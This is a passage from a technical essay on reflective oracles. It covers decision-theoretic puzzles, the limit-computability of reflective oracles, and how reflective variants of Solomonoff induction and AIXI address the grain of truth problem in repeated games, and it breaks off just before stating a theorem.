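The gap is harmless for causal agents, since Fallenstein and colleagues had already matched every equilibrium with an oracle, but it matters for the agents that cooperative oracles were meant to help. Little later work addresses equilibrium selection. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure, already known informally at MIRI, for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would produce. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines several more kinds of equilibrium for agents that are part of their environment.

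### Conditioning on one's own action

An agent could also take account of its copy by treating its own action as evidence of what the copy will do. It would rank each action by its expected utility conditional on taking it, and if it cooperates, it can expect its copy to cooperate too. But the agent cannot condition on an action it is certain not to take, because that action has probability 0.

Gary Drescher raised this difficulty in the discussion of the 2013 draft, using a version of the "5 and 10" puzzle. Let *G* now be equivalent to Pr(⌜*G*⌝) < 0.1, so that *P*(*G*) = 0.1. Action A yields 10 if *G* is false and nothing if *G* is true, and B always yields 5. Since *G* has probability 0.1, the expected value of A should be 9. Let α be the sentence "the agent chooses A". The agent chooses A if the ratio of Pr(⌜*G* and α⌝) to Pr(⌜α⌝) is below 1/2, and otherwise B.

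Drescher suggested that a coherent *P* that obeys outer reflection could give probability 1 to the claim that the ratio Pr(⌜*G* and α⌝)/Pr(⌜α⌝) is above 1/2. The agent then values A at less than 5, so it takes B. Because it takes B, *P*(α) is 0, and nothing contradicts its low estimate of A. Outer reflection allows this because it only requires both probabilities in the ratio to be closer to 0 than any positive rational number, and two infinitesimals can have any ratio.

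We can confirm this as we did for the truth-teller, by repeating the existence proof with some beliefs held fixed. We keep only distributions that assign probability 0 to α and probability 1 to the claim that Pr(⌜α⌝) is positive and the ratio is above 1/2. The sentences that describe such a distribution restrict the two values only to intervals around 0, so for a small enough δ, some model gives them the values δ and 0.9δ and makes α false. The correspondence still has nonempty values, so a fixed point exists.

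The same method, with *P*(α) held at 1 and *P*(*G*) at 0.1, gives another fixed point, where the ratio is close to 0.1 and the agent takes A. So even with no other player, the same agent using the same decision rule can get 9 or 5, depending on the fixed point.

Fallenstein had met similar problems and doubted that a stronger reflection principle could solve them. To evaluate A, the agent has to imagine a world in which it chooses A. If its probabilities in that world matched its actual ones, B would be the better action there, and the agent would choose B. Its beliefs in the imagined world must therefore differ from its actual beliefs. A known trick is to have the agent take any action to which it assigns probability 0. There is then a consistent world in which it chooses A, but in that world the agent assigns probability 0 to that world.

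Fallenstein suggested giving the agent a function from actions to utilities, so that it compares expected values directly instead of conditioning. The causal oracle agent does this with World(*a*). In Drescher's example, with *G* replaced by a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.1, the actions are worth 0.9 and 0.5 in units of 10. If 1 stands for A, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7, and every reflective oracle makes the agent take A. The drawback, which Fallenstein already saw in 2013, is that agents of this kind play Nash equilibria in games, so they defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

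## How far reflective oracles can be computed

Kakutani's theorem can be used to prove that reflective oracles exist, but the proof gives no procedure for finding their answers. No program can calculate the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle to a chosen precision, though for some reflective oracles a program can produce guesses that converge to the right values.

### Four levels of computability

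Let *f* assign a number to each input, as an oracle assigns an answer probability to each query. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- *f* is **computable** if a program outputs its exact value for every input. An example is the number of divisors of *n*.
- *f* is **estimable** if a program, given an input and a margin of error, outputs a rational number within that margin of the true value. The square root of *n* is estimable, although it usually has no exact rational value.
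- *f* is **lower semicomputable** if, for each input, a program produces an endless sequence of rational numbers that never decreases and converges to the true value. An example is the probability that a given coin-flipping program halts. After *k* steps, we can add up the probabilities of the coin sequences on which it has already halted, but we don't know how much is still to come.
- *f* is **limit-computable** if a program produces a sequence that converges to the true value but may go up and down on the way. An example is the function that is 1 for programs that run forever and 0 for programs that halt. We guess 1 and change the guess to 0 if the program halts.

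Each level includes the ones before it. For instance, we can approximate an estimable function from below by subtracting the margin from each estimate and keeping the largest result so far. Many authors say "computable" where Wyeth and colleagues say "estimable".

Ratios of lower semicomputable quantities are often only limit-computable, because the approximations to the numerator and denominator can both rise at unknown rates. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gives the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting sequences. Its probabilities for whole sequences are lower semicomputable, but its forecasts of the next symbol, which are ratios of these probabilities, are in general only limit-computable.

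### Why no reflective oracle is estimable

Suppose a program could approximate, to within 1/4, the probability that *O* answers 1 to the query (*M*, 1/2), for every program *M* that flips no coins and makes no oracle calls. If *M* outputs 1, the oracle always answers 1, so the approximation is at least 3/4. If *M* outputs 0, the approximation is at most 1/4. Let *S* be the program that takes *M* as input and outputs 1 if the approximation is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. *S* always halts, even if *M* runs forever, and it gives the same output as *M* whenever *M* outputs 0 or 1.

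No program *S* can always halt with an answer of 0 or 1 and correctly predict the output of every program that outputs 0 or 1. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program *D* that runs *S* on *D*'s own code and outputs the opposite of the result. Since *S* always halts, *D* outputs 0 or 1, but *S* predicts the wrong one. A program can list all the programs that output 1, and another can list all those that output 0. Computability theorists call these two sets inseparable because no program that always halts can tell them apart.

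The argument uses only the oracle's answers about ordinary programs. So the difficulty is that the oracle has to give some answer even about programs that never halt, not that it has to describe itself.

The answer probabilities can't all be lower semicomputable either. Suppose they were, and let *x* be the probability that *O* answers 1 to (*M*, 1/2). Let *M*′ be the machine that makes this call and outputs the opposite of the answer, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. For every rational *p* below 1 − *x*, the oracle always answers 1 to (*M*′, *p*), so the lower approximations to the probability of this answer eventually exceed 1/2. Once they do, we know that 1 − *x* is at least *p*, so *x* is at most 1 − *p*. These upper bounds come as close to *x* as we like. Together with the lower bounds, they make *x* estimable, which we have just ruled out.

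### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm goes through a list of all queries and builds larger and larger finite approximations, called partial oracles. A partial oracle of level *k* assigns each of the first *k* queries a probability that the oracle answers 1, and this probability is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.

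To test a partial oracle, we run the machines in its *k* queries for *k* steps each. If a machine calls the oracle on a listed query with value *v*, it receives 1 with probability *v* − 1/2ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − *v* − 1/2ᵏ, where we replace negative numbers by 0. Otherwise it stops without output, as it also does if it calls the oracle on a query that is not yet on the list. These rules can only lose output, so the resulting output probabilities are underestimates. The partial oracle passes if two conditions hold for every listed query (*M*, *p*):

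- If the underestimate for output 1 is greater than *p*, the query has value 1.
- If the underestimate for output 0 is greater than 1 − *p*, the query has value 0.

A program can carry out this test, because *k* steps involve only finitely many coin flips and oracle calls.

The liar machine *M* outputs 1 − *O*(*M*, 0.3), and every reflective oracle answers 1 to its query with probability 0.7. Suppose the query is on the list at level 10 and ten steps are enough to run the machine. If *v* is below 0.7 − 1/1024, the underestimate for output 1 is above 0.3, so *v* would have to be 1, and if *v* is above 0.7 + 1/1024, it would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so only 716/1024 and 717/1024 pass.

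A partial oracle of level *k* + 1 extends one of level *k* if no value on the first *k* queries changes by more than 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a partial oracle of level 1 that passes the test.
2. Look through its extensions, of which there are finitely many, for one that passes.
3. If there is one, move to it and repeat step 2. If there is none, or the search has already tried them all, go back a level and try the next candidate there.

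The search never runs out of candidates. Rounding any reflective oracle's answer probabilities on the first *k* queries to the nearest multiples of 1/2ᵏ gives an oracle that passes the test. If an underestimate is greater than *p*, the true probability is too, so the reflective oracle answers 1 with certainty, and rounding leaves 1 unchanged. The same argument applies to the answer 0. Each rounded oracle extends the one before, so they form an infinite path for the search to find.

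Each level has only finitely many partial oracles. If one of them leads only to dead ends, it has finitely many continuations, and the search eventually exhausts them and moves on. So at every level, the search eventually reaches a partial oracle that it never abandons.

The values in these final partial oracles converge because the permitted changes halve at each level. The underestimates rise towards the machines' true output probabilities under the limiting oracle. This step needs the margin of 1/2ᵏ used by Wyeth and colleagues. Leike and colleagues' definition has only half that margin, although their proof relies on the full one. If a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, then from some level on its underestimate also exceeds *p*, so its query has value 1. The same argument applies to output 0, so the limiting oracle is reflective.

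### Why the result was unexpected

Wyeth and colleagues write that, after the original proof, it seemed that the completions of machines might not even be expressible in the arithmetic hierarchy. This hierarchy contains everything that formulas of arithmetic can define, so reflective oracles might have been as far from computable as the distributions that satisfy Gaifman's condition. Limit-computable functions are near the bottom of the hierarchy, since a program with a halting oracle can estimate them. A search for a reflective oracle works because any violation of the reflection conditions can be detected after finitely many steps and at some finite precision.

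*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the construction as a new proof that reflective oracles exist. I think that overstates it, because the argument that the search never runs out of candidates assumes that a reflective oracle exists. We can remove this assumption with the finite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. For each *k*, we consider only the first *k* queries, run their machines for *k* steps, and treat calls to other queries as stopping without output. The theorem gives *k* answer probabilities that satisfy the reflection conditions for these shortened runs. Rounding them for each level from 1 to *k* gives a path of length *k* that passes every test. Since there are such paths of every length and only finitely many partial oracles at each level, there is an infinite path.

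### A single cutoff for each machine

Leike and colleagues' test does not require a single cutoff for each machine, so the search finds a reflective oracle only in the looser sense. A binary search for a cutoff can end at a random point, and they use the average endpoint to define the completion. For example, an oracle could answer every query about the looping machine *L* with a fair coin flip. The binary search would be equally likely to end anywhere from 0 to 1, so the completion would assign probability 1/2 to output 1. With a step oracle, the binary search always ends at the same cutoff.

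Wyeth and colleagues proved that some step oracle is also limit-computable. Their proof adds two requirements to the test. For each machine, the values must never increase as the threshold *p* rises, and at most one listed threshold may have a value other than 0 or 1. Later changes are too small to bring such a value to 0 or 1 at any level, so the exceptional threshold stays the same. Every other threshold has the value 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it.

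They also extended the definition and both proofs to machines with more than two output symbols. With two symbols, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, but with three, the oracle needs a cutoff for each symbol, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. Without this requirement, all three cutoffs for *L* could be 0.9. The existence proof needs little change, because the set of probability triples that add up to 1 is convex and compact.

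The search includes another test. For each machine, the sum over symbols of the largest listed threshold with value 1 must be at most 1, and the sum over symbols of the smallest listed threshold with value 0 must be at least 1. A partial oracle that gives value 1 at threshold 1/2 for all three symbols fails, because the first sum is 1.5. As more thresholds join the list, both sums approach the sum of the cutoffs, so the cutoffs must add up to exactly 1.

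An agent may have one set of symbols for its actions and another for its observations. Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle for both sets, which keeps track of which set a symbol belongs to. Separate oracles would not work, because each would have to answer questions about machines that call the other.

### Easier than the halting problem

Scott Aaronson calls the task that *S* would have performed the consistent guessing problem. Given a program that outputs 0 or 1 or runs forever, a consistent guesser must give the program's output if it has one, and can give either answer if it doesn't. Anyone with a reflective oracle can make a consistent guesser by asking the oracle about (*M*, 1/2) once for each program *M* and recording the answers.

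Conversely, a consistent guesser lets us find a reflective oracle without going back a level. Suppose we must choose between two extensions, A and B, at least one of which we can continue forever. We write a program that explores the continuations of both and outputs 1 if B runs out of continuations first, or 0 if A does. We take A if the guesser outputs 1 for this program and B if it outputs 0. If only one extension continues forever, the program halts and we take that extension. If both do, we can take either. With more than two extensions, we compare the winner with the next one. The values at level *k* are then within 1/2ᵏ of their limits, so finding a reflective oracle is exactly as hard as consistent guessing.

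*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no single machine can solve the halting problem whichever consistent guesser it is given. The proof uses the fact that if a machine halts with every consistent guesser, a program can eventually confirm this from finitely many facts about ordinary programs. Suppose a machine could turn any consistent guesser into a halting oracle. Then a program could also confirm that a machine with a halting oracle halts, whenever it does. A halting oracle could determine whether the program ever confirms this, and so solve the halting problem for machines with halting oracles, which is impossible.

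A reader commenting on *The consistent guessing problem* cites a stronger result, the low basis theorem, which implies that some reflective oracles are "low". An oracle is low if the halting problem for machines that can use it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable, as Wyeth and colleagues note, because the cutoff for *L* can be any number. An oracle can fail to be limit-computable even when its cutoff for *L* is limit-computable. For example, a cutoff whose digits record which ordinary programs halt is limit-computable, but an oracle with that cutoff solves the halting problem, which no limit-computable reflective oracle can do. Every estimable probability distribution is available with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distribution is available with all of them.

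### No stopping rule and no error bound

Leike and colleagues compare a program for a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is interrupted. The answer is close to the true one if the program has run long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has.

Suppose a program runs for a million steps and then outputs 1. If the search starts by giving the program's query at threshold 1/2 the value 0, this value passes the test until level 1,000,000, when the test requires the value 1. Small changes cannot take the value from 0 to 1, so the search has to return to the level where the query joined the list and discard everything it has built since. If the program instead never halted, the value could stay 0 forever. A rule for when to stop waiting would have to distinguish these cases. No reflective oracle has a computable bound on the remaining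 error, because such a bound would make the answer probabilities estimable.

The search is also too slow to be practical. At level 10 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ partial oracles, even though they cover only ten queries. For the finite sets of queries that Fallenstein and colleagues convert to games, an algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can replace the search.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes another computable variant, which must be right only about machines that run quickly. Limiting each machine's own running time is not enough, because a machine could simulate a slow program for *n* steps and, if the program had not finished, call the oracle about itself with an exponentially larger *n*. A chain of such calls would reveal the output of any program that halts. The post therefore sets one limit for the whole chain, so that only finitely many queries matter. It describes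 its results as "super-preliminary", and one reader objected that its existence proof was not rigorous.

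## Learning about other learners: the grain of truth problem

Oracle agents in a one-shot game have nothing to learn, because each starts with a complete program for its world, including the other players, and the oracle supplies correct probabilities for their moves. Players who don't know each other's strategies have to learn them by observation. Bayesian learning can succeed only if the learner's prior does not rule out the truth, and here the truth includes another learner, whose prior is partly about the first. The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

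### Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the worlds they leave out

Solomonoff induction predicts an endless sequence of bits from the part seen so far. Its hypotheses are programs, and a program *k* bits long gets a prior weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so simple explanations start out more probable. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) begins by fixing a reference machine. If the hypothesis ν has weight *w*(ν) and gives the string *x* the probability ν(*x*), the predictor ξ gives *x* the probability

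ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*(ν) ν(*x*), summed over all hypotheses ν.

Its forecast that the next bit is 1 is the ratio of ξ(*x*1) to ξ(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1.

No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*(ν) ν(*x*) for every hypothesis ν and every string *x*, a property called dominance. Suppose the true source has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Then ξ assigns the observed sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times its true probability, however long the sequence gets. If the forecasts stayed noticeably wrong, the ratio of ξ's probability to the true probability would keep shrinking and eventually fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities.

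Ideally, the hypotheses would be all the programs that always produce a next bit, but no program can list exactly those. Solomonoff's class therefore includes programs that sometimes fail to produce one. Such a program defines a semimeasure, whose probabilities for *x*0 and *x*1 may add up to less than its probability for *x*. The mixture ξ is in this class, but as we saw, its forecasts are only limit-computable, so a world that uses them can fall outside the class.

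An example is a world that always outputs the bit to which ξ assigns the lower probability. ξ gives each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first *n* of them at most 2⁻ⁿ. If this world were a hypothesis with positive weight *w*, ξ would have to give them at least *w* for every *n*, but 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below *w*. Giving the hypotheses a stronger deterministic oracle does not help. Kusum notes that for any such oracle, the best predictor over machines with that oracle makes forecasts that those machines cannot compute.

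Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the method from predicting to acting. In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which give probabilities for the next observation and reward given the history so far. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under its mixture, discounting later rewards to keep the total finite. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although there is a limit-computable version that comes within ε of the optimum. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and MIRI gives this as the reason for a reflective variant.

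### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether rational players would learn to play a Nash equilibrium. In their model, players repeat the same game forever. Each player sees everyone's moves and knows its own payoffs but not the others'. It has independent beliefs about each opponent's strategy and maximizes its expected discounted payoff given those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer also assume that any set of infinite histories with positive probability under the actual strategies has positive probability under each player's beliefs. A prior satisfies this condition if it gives the actual strategies some positive probability, however small, which is called the grain of truth.

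Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is almost surely a round after which the players behave, to within ε, as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own. The proof uses dominance to show that a player with a grain of truth learns to forecast its opponents' moves. Since the player maximizes its payoff given its forecasts, it eventually responds almost optimally to their actual moves. It may stay wrong about what they would do in situations that never arise, so the theorem covers the players' behavior but not their full strategies.

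The condition is hard to satisfy because the player's prior has to cover the opponents' strategies, which are best responses to priors of their own. A class that contains only one equilibrium strategy for each player works, but then nobody has anything to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because it is uncountable and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies.

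### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example based on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose, as before, that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, and let each round count 0.9 times as much as the one before. The strategy *g*ₜ cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class consists of all these grim-trigger strategies, including *g*_∞, which never defects first.

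Every best response to beliefs about this class is also in the class. Once either player defects, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should do the same. Until then, the only decision is when to defect first. Against a known *g*₅, for example, the best plan is to cooperate for three rounds and defect in the fourth, which is *g*₄. A player who is unsure of the opponent's *t* cooperates until the opponent seems too likely to defect, and then defects. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

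Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks the property. Suppose a player thinks its opponent is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or a constant defector. Cooperating from the start is worth 10 against tit-for-tat and −1 against the defector, an average of 4.5. Defecting in the first round is slightly better. If the opponent also defected, the player keeps defecting and gets 0. If the opponent cooperated, it must be tit-for-tat, and the player cooperates from then on, even though the opponent will defect once in reply. This plan is worth 9.2 against tit-for-tat, so its average is 4.6. The plan is neither tit-for-tat nor a grim trigger, and adding it to the class would create new beliefs with new best responses.

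### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that the problem is general. His results cover repeated games such as Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who has to commit to a move openly does worse than one who can reply. For such games, no class of strategies has all of the following properties:

- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the others' moves.
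- **Caution and symmetry.** The class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- **Purity.** There is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for every strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class only ever takes actions to which the first strategy gives a probability above δ.
- **Consistency.** Each player always has an almost optimal response in the class.

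Matching Pennies shows why. Suppose Ann wants the pennies to match, Bob wants them to differ, and Ann has an almost optimal strategy in the class. By purity, there is a deterministic strategy *d* that only takes actions Ann takes with probability above δ. By symmetry, Bob can use the strategy that always plays the opposite of *d*. By learnability, Ann comes to predict Bob's moves, so she should almost always match them. But in every round, she plays *d*'s move, which loses, with probability above δ.

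Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, which has probability 0 with random payoffs. So the players almost surely make definite choices. If they also learned to predict each other, each would respond to the other's definite choice, and they could not both win. They therefore fail to learn to predict each other, or fail to act rationally on their predictions.

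### A predictor among its own hypotheses

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces ordinary programs with machines that can use a reflective oracle. A hypothesis is a machine that takes the bits so far and outputs the next one, possibly at random. The machine may run forever on some strings, so we use its completion. The probability of a whole string is the product of the completed probabilities of its successive bits.

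This solves the problem of listing the hypotheses. A program can list all the machines, and each machine's completion is a proper probability distribution. Any machine with the oracle can estimate that distribution's forecasts by binary search. Completion does not change a machine that always halts, so the list includes every distribution that such machines can produce.

Reflective Solomonoff induction then predicts the bit after a string *x* as follows:

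1. Draw a machine at random according to the prior weights, and convert it into one that always halts.
2. Accept this machine with the probability that it would have produced *x*. To do this, run it on each beginning of *x* in turn and accept it if it outputs the correct next bit every time. Otherwise, return to step 1.
3. Run the accepted machine on *x* and output the result.

The procedure accepts each machine with a probability proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data, as in Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two hypotheses with equal weights, a fair coin and a source that always outputs 1, and *x* is 111. The procedure accepts the coin one time in eight and the constant source every time. The constant source then has posterior probability 8/9, and the next output is 1 with probability 17/18.

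The whole procedure is a machine that takes a string, calls the oracle and outputs a bit, so it is one of its own hypotheses. The contrarian world is another. It calls the oracle to find out whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose the predictor currently gives the contrarian hypothesis a posterior weight of 0.2, and its other hypotheses together give the bit 1 a probability of 0.55. If the contrarian world outputs 1 with probability *e*, the forecast is

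0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2*e* = 0.44 + 0.2*e*.

If the forecast were above 1/2, *e* would be 0 and the forecast 0.44. If it were below 1/2, *e* would be 1 and the forecast 0.64. Both cases are contradictory, so the forecast is exactly 1/2 and *e* is 0.3. This solution is possible because the oracle can randomize at a tie, which lets the contrarian world behave in the way that makes the tie exact.

At first, the contrarian hypothesis may have too little weight for this. If its weight is 0.05 and the other hypotheses give the bit 1 a probability of 0.7, the forecast is above 1/2 whatever *e* is. The world then outputs 0, which raises the weight of the contrarian hypothesis to about 0.15. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every world that a machine with the oracle can generate, including this one. The contrarian world makes any forecast other than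 1/2 wrong by more than 1/2, so convergence implies that from some point on, every forecast is exactly 1/2.

### A mixture that belongs to the class it dominates

A reader commenting on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this sampling procedure works only if the weights are estimable. Solomonoff induction usually gives a hypothesis the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its shortest description. A program can only approximate these weights from below, and they add up to less than 1.

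The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues proposed a construction that allows such weights, and Wyeth and colleagues worked it out in detail. The obstacle is again that forecasts are ratios of quantities that we can only approximate from below. The solution is a machine *Q* that uses its own completed probabilities as the denominator. Let *Q̄*(*x*) be the probability that the completion of *Q* gives to *x*. On input *x*, *Q* does the following:

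1. It obtains its own code, by Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. It estimates *Q̄*(*x*) by binary search with the oracle. This requires only its completed forecasts for shorter strings, so there is no circle.
3. It outputs the next bit *b* with probability Σ *w*(ν) ν(*xb*) / *Q̄*(*x*), and runs forever with whatever probability is left. Lower approximations to these probabilities are enough for sampling.

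The oracle's completion can only add to these probabilities, so *Q̄*(*xb*) is at least the product of *Q̄*(*x*) and the expression in step 3. This product equals Σ *w*(ν) ν(*xb*). By induction on the length of the string, *Q̄* dominates every hypothesis. The same inequality keeps the probabilities in step 3 from adding up to more than 1. *Q̄* also belongs to the class, because it is the completion of a machine with the oracle.

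Hypotheses can therefore use the mixture's own forecasts, and Kusum shows that this lets the mixture learn more. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's original mixture can fail to learn this regularity if someone chooses the odd bits using the mixture's forecasts. The reflective mixture always learns it, because its class includes the hypothesis that repeats the previous bit at even positions and copies the mixture's forecasts at odd ones. The mixture therefore dominates this hypothesis. The two agree at odd positions, so the mixture can lose only a bounded amount at even ones.

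Kusum extends the argument to computable rules that give only a range for the next bit's probability. If the rule takes *K* bits to describe, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted ranges is at most (*K* + *C*)(ln 2)/2, where *C* is a constant. When *K* + *C* is 100, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside their range is below 3,500, however long the sequence is. A player can therefore learn a regularity in an opponent's behaviour without a full model of the opponent.

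### Best responses in the same class

A reflective version of AIXI also needs to choose actions. For any environment in the class, a machine with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision. It calculates the best achievable reward over the next *m* rounds, which involves only finitely many histories. Later rounds can add at most their total discount weight, which shrinks to 0 as *m* grows.

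Sufficiently precise estimates of two actions' values will eventually show which action is better, unless the two are equally good. In that case, a strategy that waited for the estimates to show a difference would never act. The agent therefore compares the values with an oracle call, as in the one-shot game, and lets the oracle break ties.

So every environment in the class has an optimal strategy that is computable with the same oracle. The mixture itself is one such environment, and its optimal strategy is that of a Bayesian agent with a prior over the whole class. An environment that contains such agents is also computable with the oracle, so it is already in the class. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal strategies always exist but typically can't be computed with the oracle, because of ties.

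*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls reflective AIXI "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach" to agents that are part of their world. With a limit-computable oracle, the agent has an anytime algorithm, which exact AIXI lacks. The main limitation, according to the paper, is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement.

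### The 2016 solution and its gaps

The 2016 paper claimed a full solution to the grain of truth problem. It proved that the class of environments computable with a reflective oracle contains every computable environment and also the environments that contain Bayesian agents. It also proved that when all players know the game and each other's strategies, their optimal strategies form a Nash equilibrium that machines with the oracle can compute. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each strategy is also optimal after histories that the players never reach. The paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and it proved a separate convergence theorem for players who do not know the game.

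Eight years later, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, wrote that the earlier paper had not formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. Kalai and Lehrer's players have separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, but the paper constructed only a class of environments, not the class of strategies those beliefs need. It also claimed, wrongly, that all players must know that the others are Bayesian.

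The later paper constructs the class of all strategies computable with a given reflective oracle, and a dominant mixture ζ within it. Its theorem for Bayesian players has these conditions:

- The game is computable and repeats forever, and each player sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs.
- Each player's belief about every opponent's strategy is ζ.
- Each player uses a strategy from the class that is optimal given its beliefs.

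The strategies are then in the class that ζ dominates, which provides the grain of truth. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, for every ε > 0, play almost surely comes to resemble that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

### Matching Pennies, over and over

A Bayesian player never needs to randomize, because some single action is always optimal given its beliefs. If Bob has mostly chosen heads so far, Ann will probably just choose heads, instead of tossing a coin as the equilibrium of Matching Pennies requires. Yet the theorem implies that both players end up close to that equilibrium.

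We can see how this happens if the players care only about the current round. Ann plays heads if her forecast that Bob will play heads is above 1/2, and tails if it is below. Bob plays tails if his forecast that Ann will play heads is above 1/2, and heads if it is below. At exactly 1/2, each plays whatever the oracle answers. Because of dominance, each player's forecasts converge to the other's actual probabilities, so from some round on, every forecast is off by less than 1/2.

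Suppose that after this round Ann's forecast is above 1/2. She plays heads for certain, so Bob's forecast about her must be above 1/2, and he plays tails for certain. But then Ann's forecast about Bob is wrong by more than 1/2, which can no longer happen. A forecast below 1/2 leads to the same contradiction, and so does any forecast by Bob other than 1/2. So from some round on, both forecasts are exactly 1/2. Both players are then indifferent, and the oracle's answers determine their choices. Since the forecasts also converge to the true probabilities, the oracle's answers must approach an even mixture.

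Wyeth and colleagues describe this outcome for players who discount the future heavily. Patient players also come close to an even mixture, because the game is zero-sum. Let a win be worth 1, let each round count γ times as much as the one before, and scale payoffs so that winning forever is worth 1. Either player can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. If Ann plays heads with probability *p* in the current round, Bob can exploit this once and then toss coins, for an average of 1/2 + (1 − γ)|*p* − 1/2|. In an ε-Nash equilibrium he gets at least this amount minus ε, and at most 1/2 + ε, because Ann gets at least 1/2 − ε. So *p* differs from 1/2 by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The theorem holds for every ε, so *p* approaches 1/2 for any fixed γ below 1, although patient players may take longer.

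### How the class escapes the impossibility results

The class lacks one of Nachbar's four properties, purity. Wyeth and colleagues prove this by constructing a diagonal strategy. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, … be a list of all the machines. In round *t*, the diagonal strategy queries the oracle on whether *T*ₜ would choose action 1 with probability above 1/2, and does the opposite of the answer. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some *T*ₜ in the list, so in round *t* it takes an action to which the diagonal strategy gives probability 0. So no deterministic strategy in the class always chooses actions that the diagonal strategy might take.

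The same fact makes the players randomize in Matching Pennies. A deterministic rule for breaking ties, such as "play heads whenever both actions are equally good", would be just as rational, but a machine with the oracle generally can't carry it out because it can't detect exact ties. If Ann could follow such a rule, Bob might have no hypothesis that describes her.

The response to Foster and Young is less complete. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so payoffs cannot be perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. Within the class, the oracle can make two actions equal in value, because it determines how to complete machines that do not halt and so influences every forecast. The result therefore depends on a machine with the oracle being able to compute the payoffs. If someone fixes the oracle first and then draws the payoffs at random, the probability of this is 0. Every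 number is computable with some reflective oracle, so one could choose the oracle after the payoffs, but that oracle would contain information about each player's private payoffs, which Foster and Young's players do not have.

### Players who do not know the game

Suppose the players do not know the rules, or even that there are other players. Each has a prior over all the environments computable with the oracle. This class includes the true game and opponents, so the players have a grain of truth. Bayesian players can still fail to reach an equilibrium, because they may never try the actions that would show them that their beliefs are wrong.

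Leike and colleagues give an example in Matching Pennies. Ann repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and Bob always plays heads. Ann wins when their choices match, which happens in two thirds of the rounds, and Bob wins the rest. Bob could win every round by learning Ann's pattern, and Ann could win every round by always playing heads. But suppose Bob has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, which gives a probability of 90% to environments where any departure from always playing heads brings a reward of 0 forever. Departing is then worth at most 0.1 to him, while staying is worth about 0.33. As long as he keeps playing heads, he gets no evidence against these environments. Ann can have a similar prior that keeps her to her own pattern.

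Thompson sampling avoids this trap by exploring at random. The player draws one environment from its posterior distribution, acts optimally for that environment for an effective horizon, then updates its posterior and draws again. The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which only a small fraction of the total discount weight remains. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the fraction is 1%, the horizon is 44 rounds. The fraction shrinks to 0 over time, so the horizon gets longer. With the dogmatic prior, Bob would sometimes draw an environment without the punishment, try tails, and discover that he isn't punished.

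A strategy is an ε-best response at a given point if its expected future reward is within ε of the best achievable from there. The theorem is as follows:

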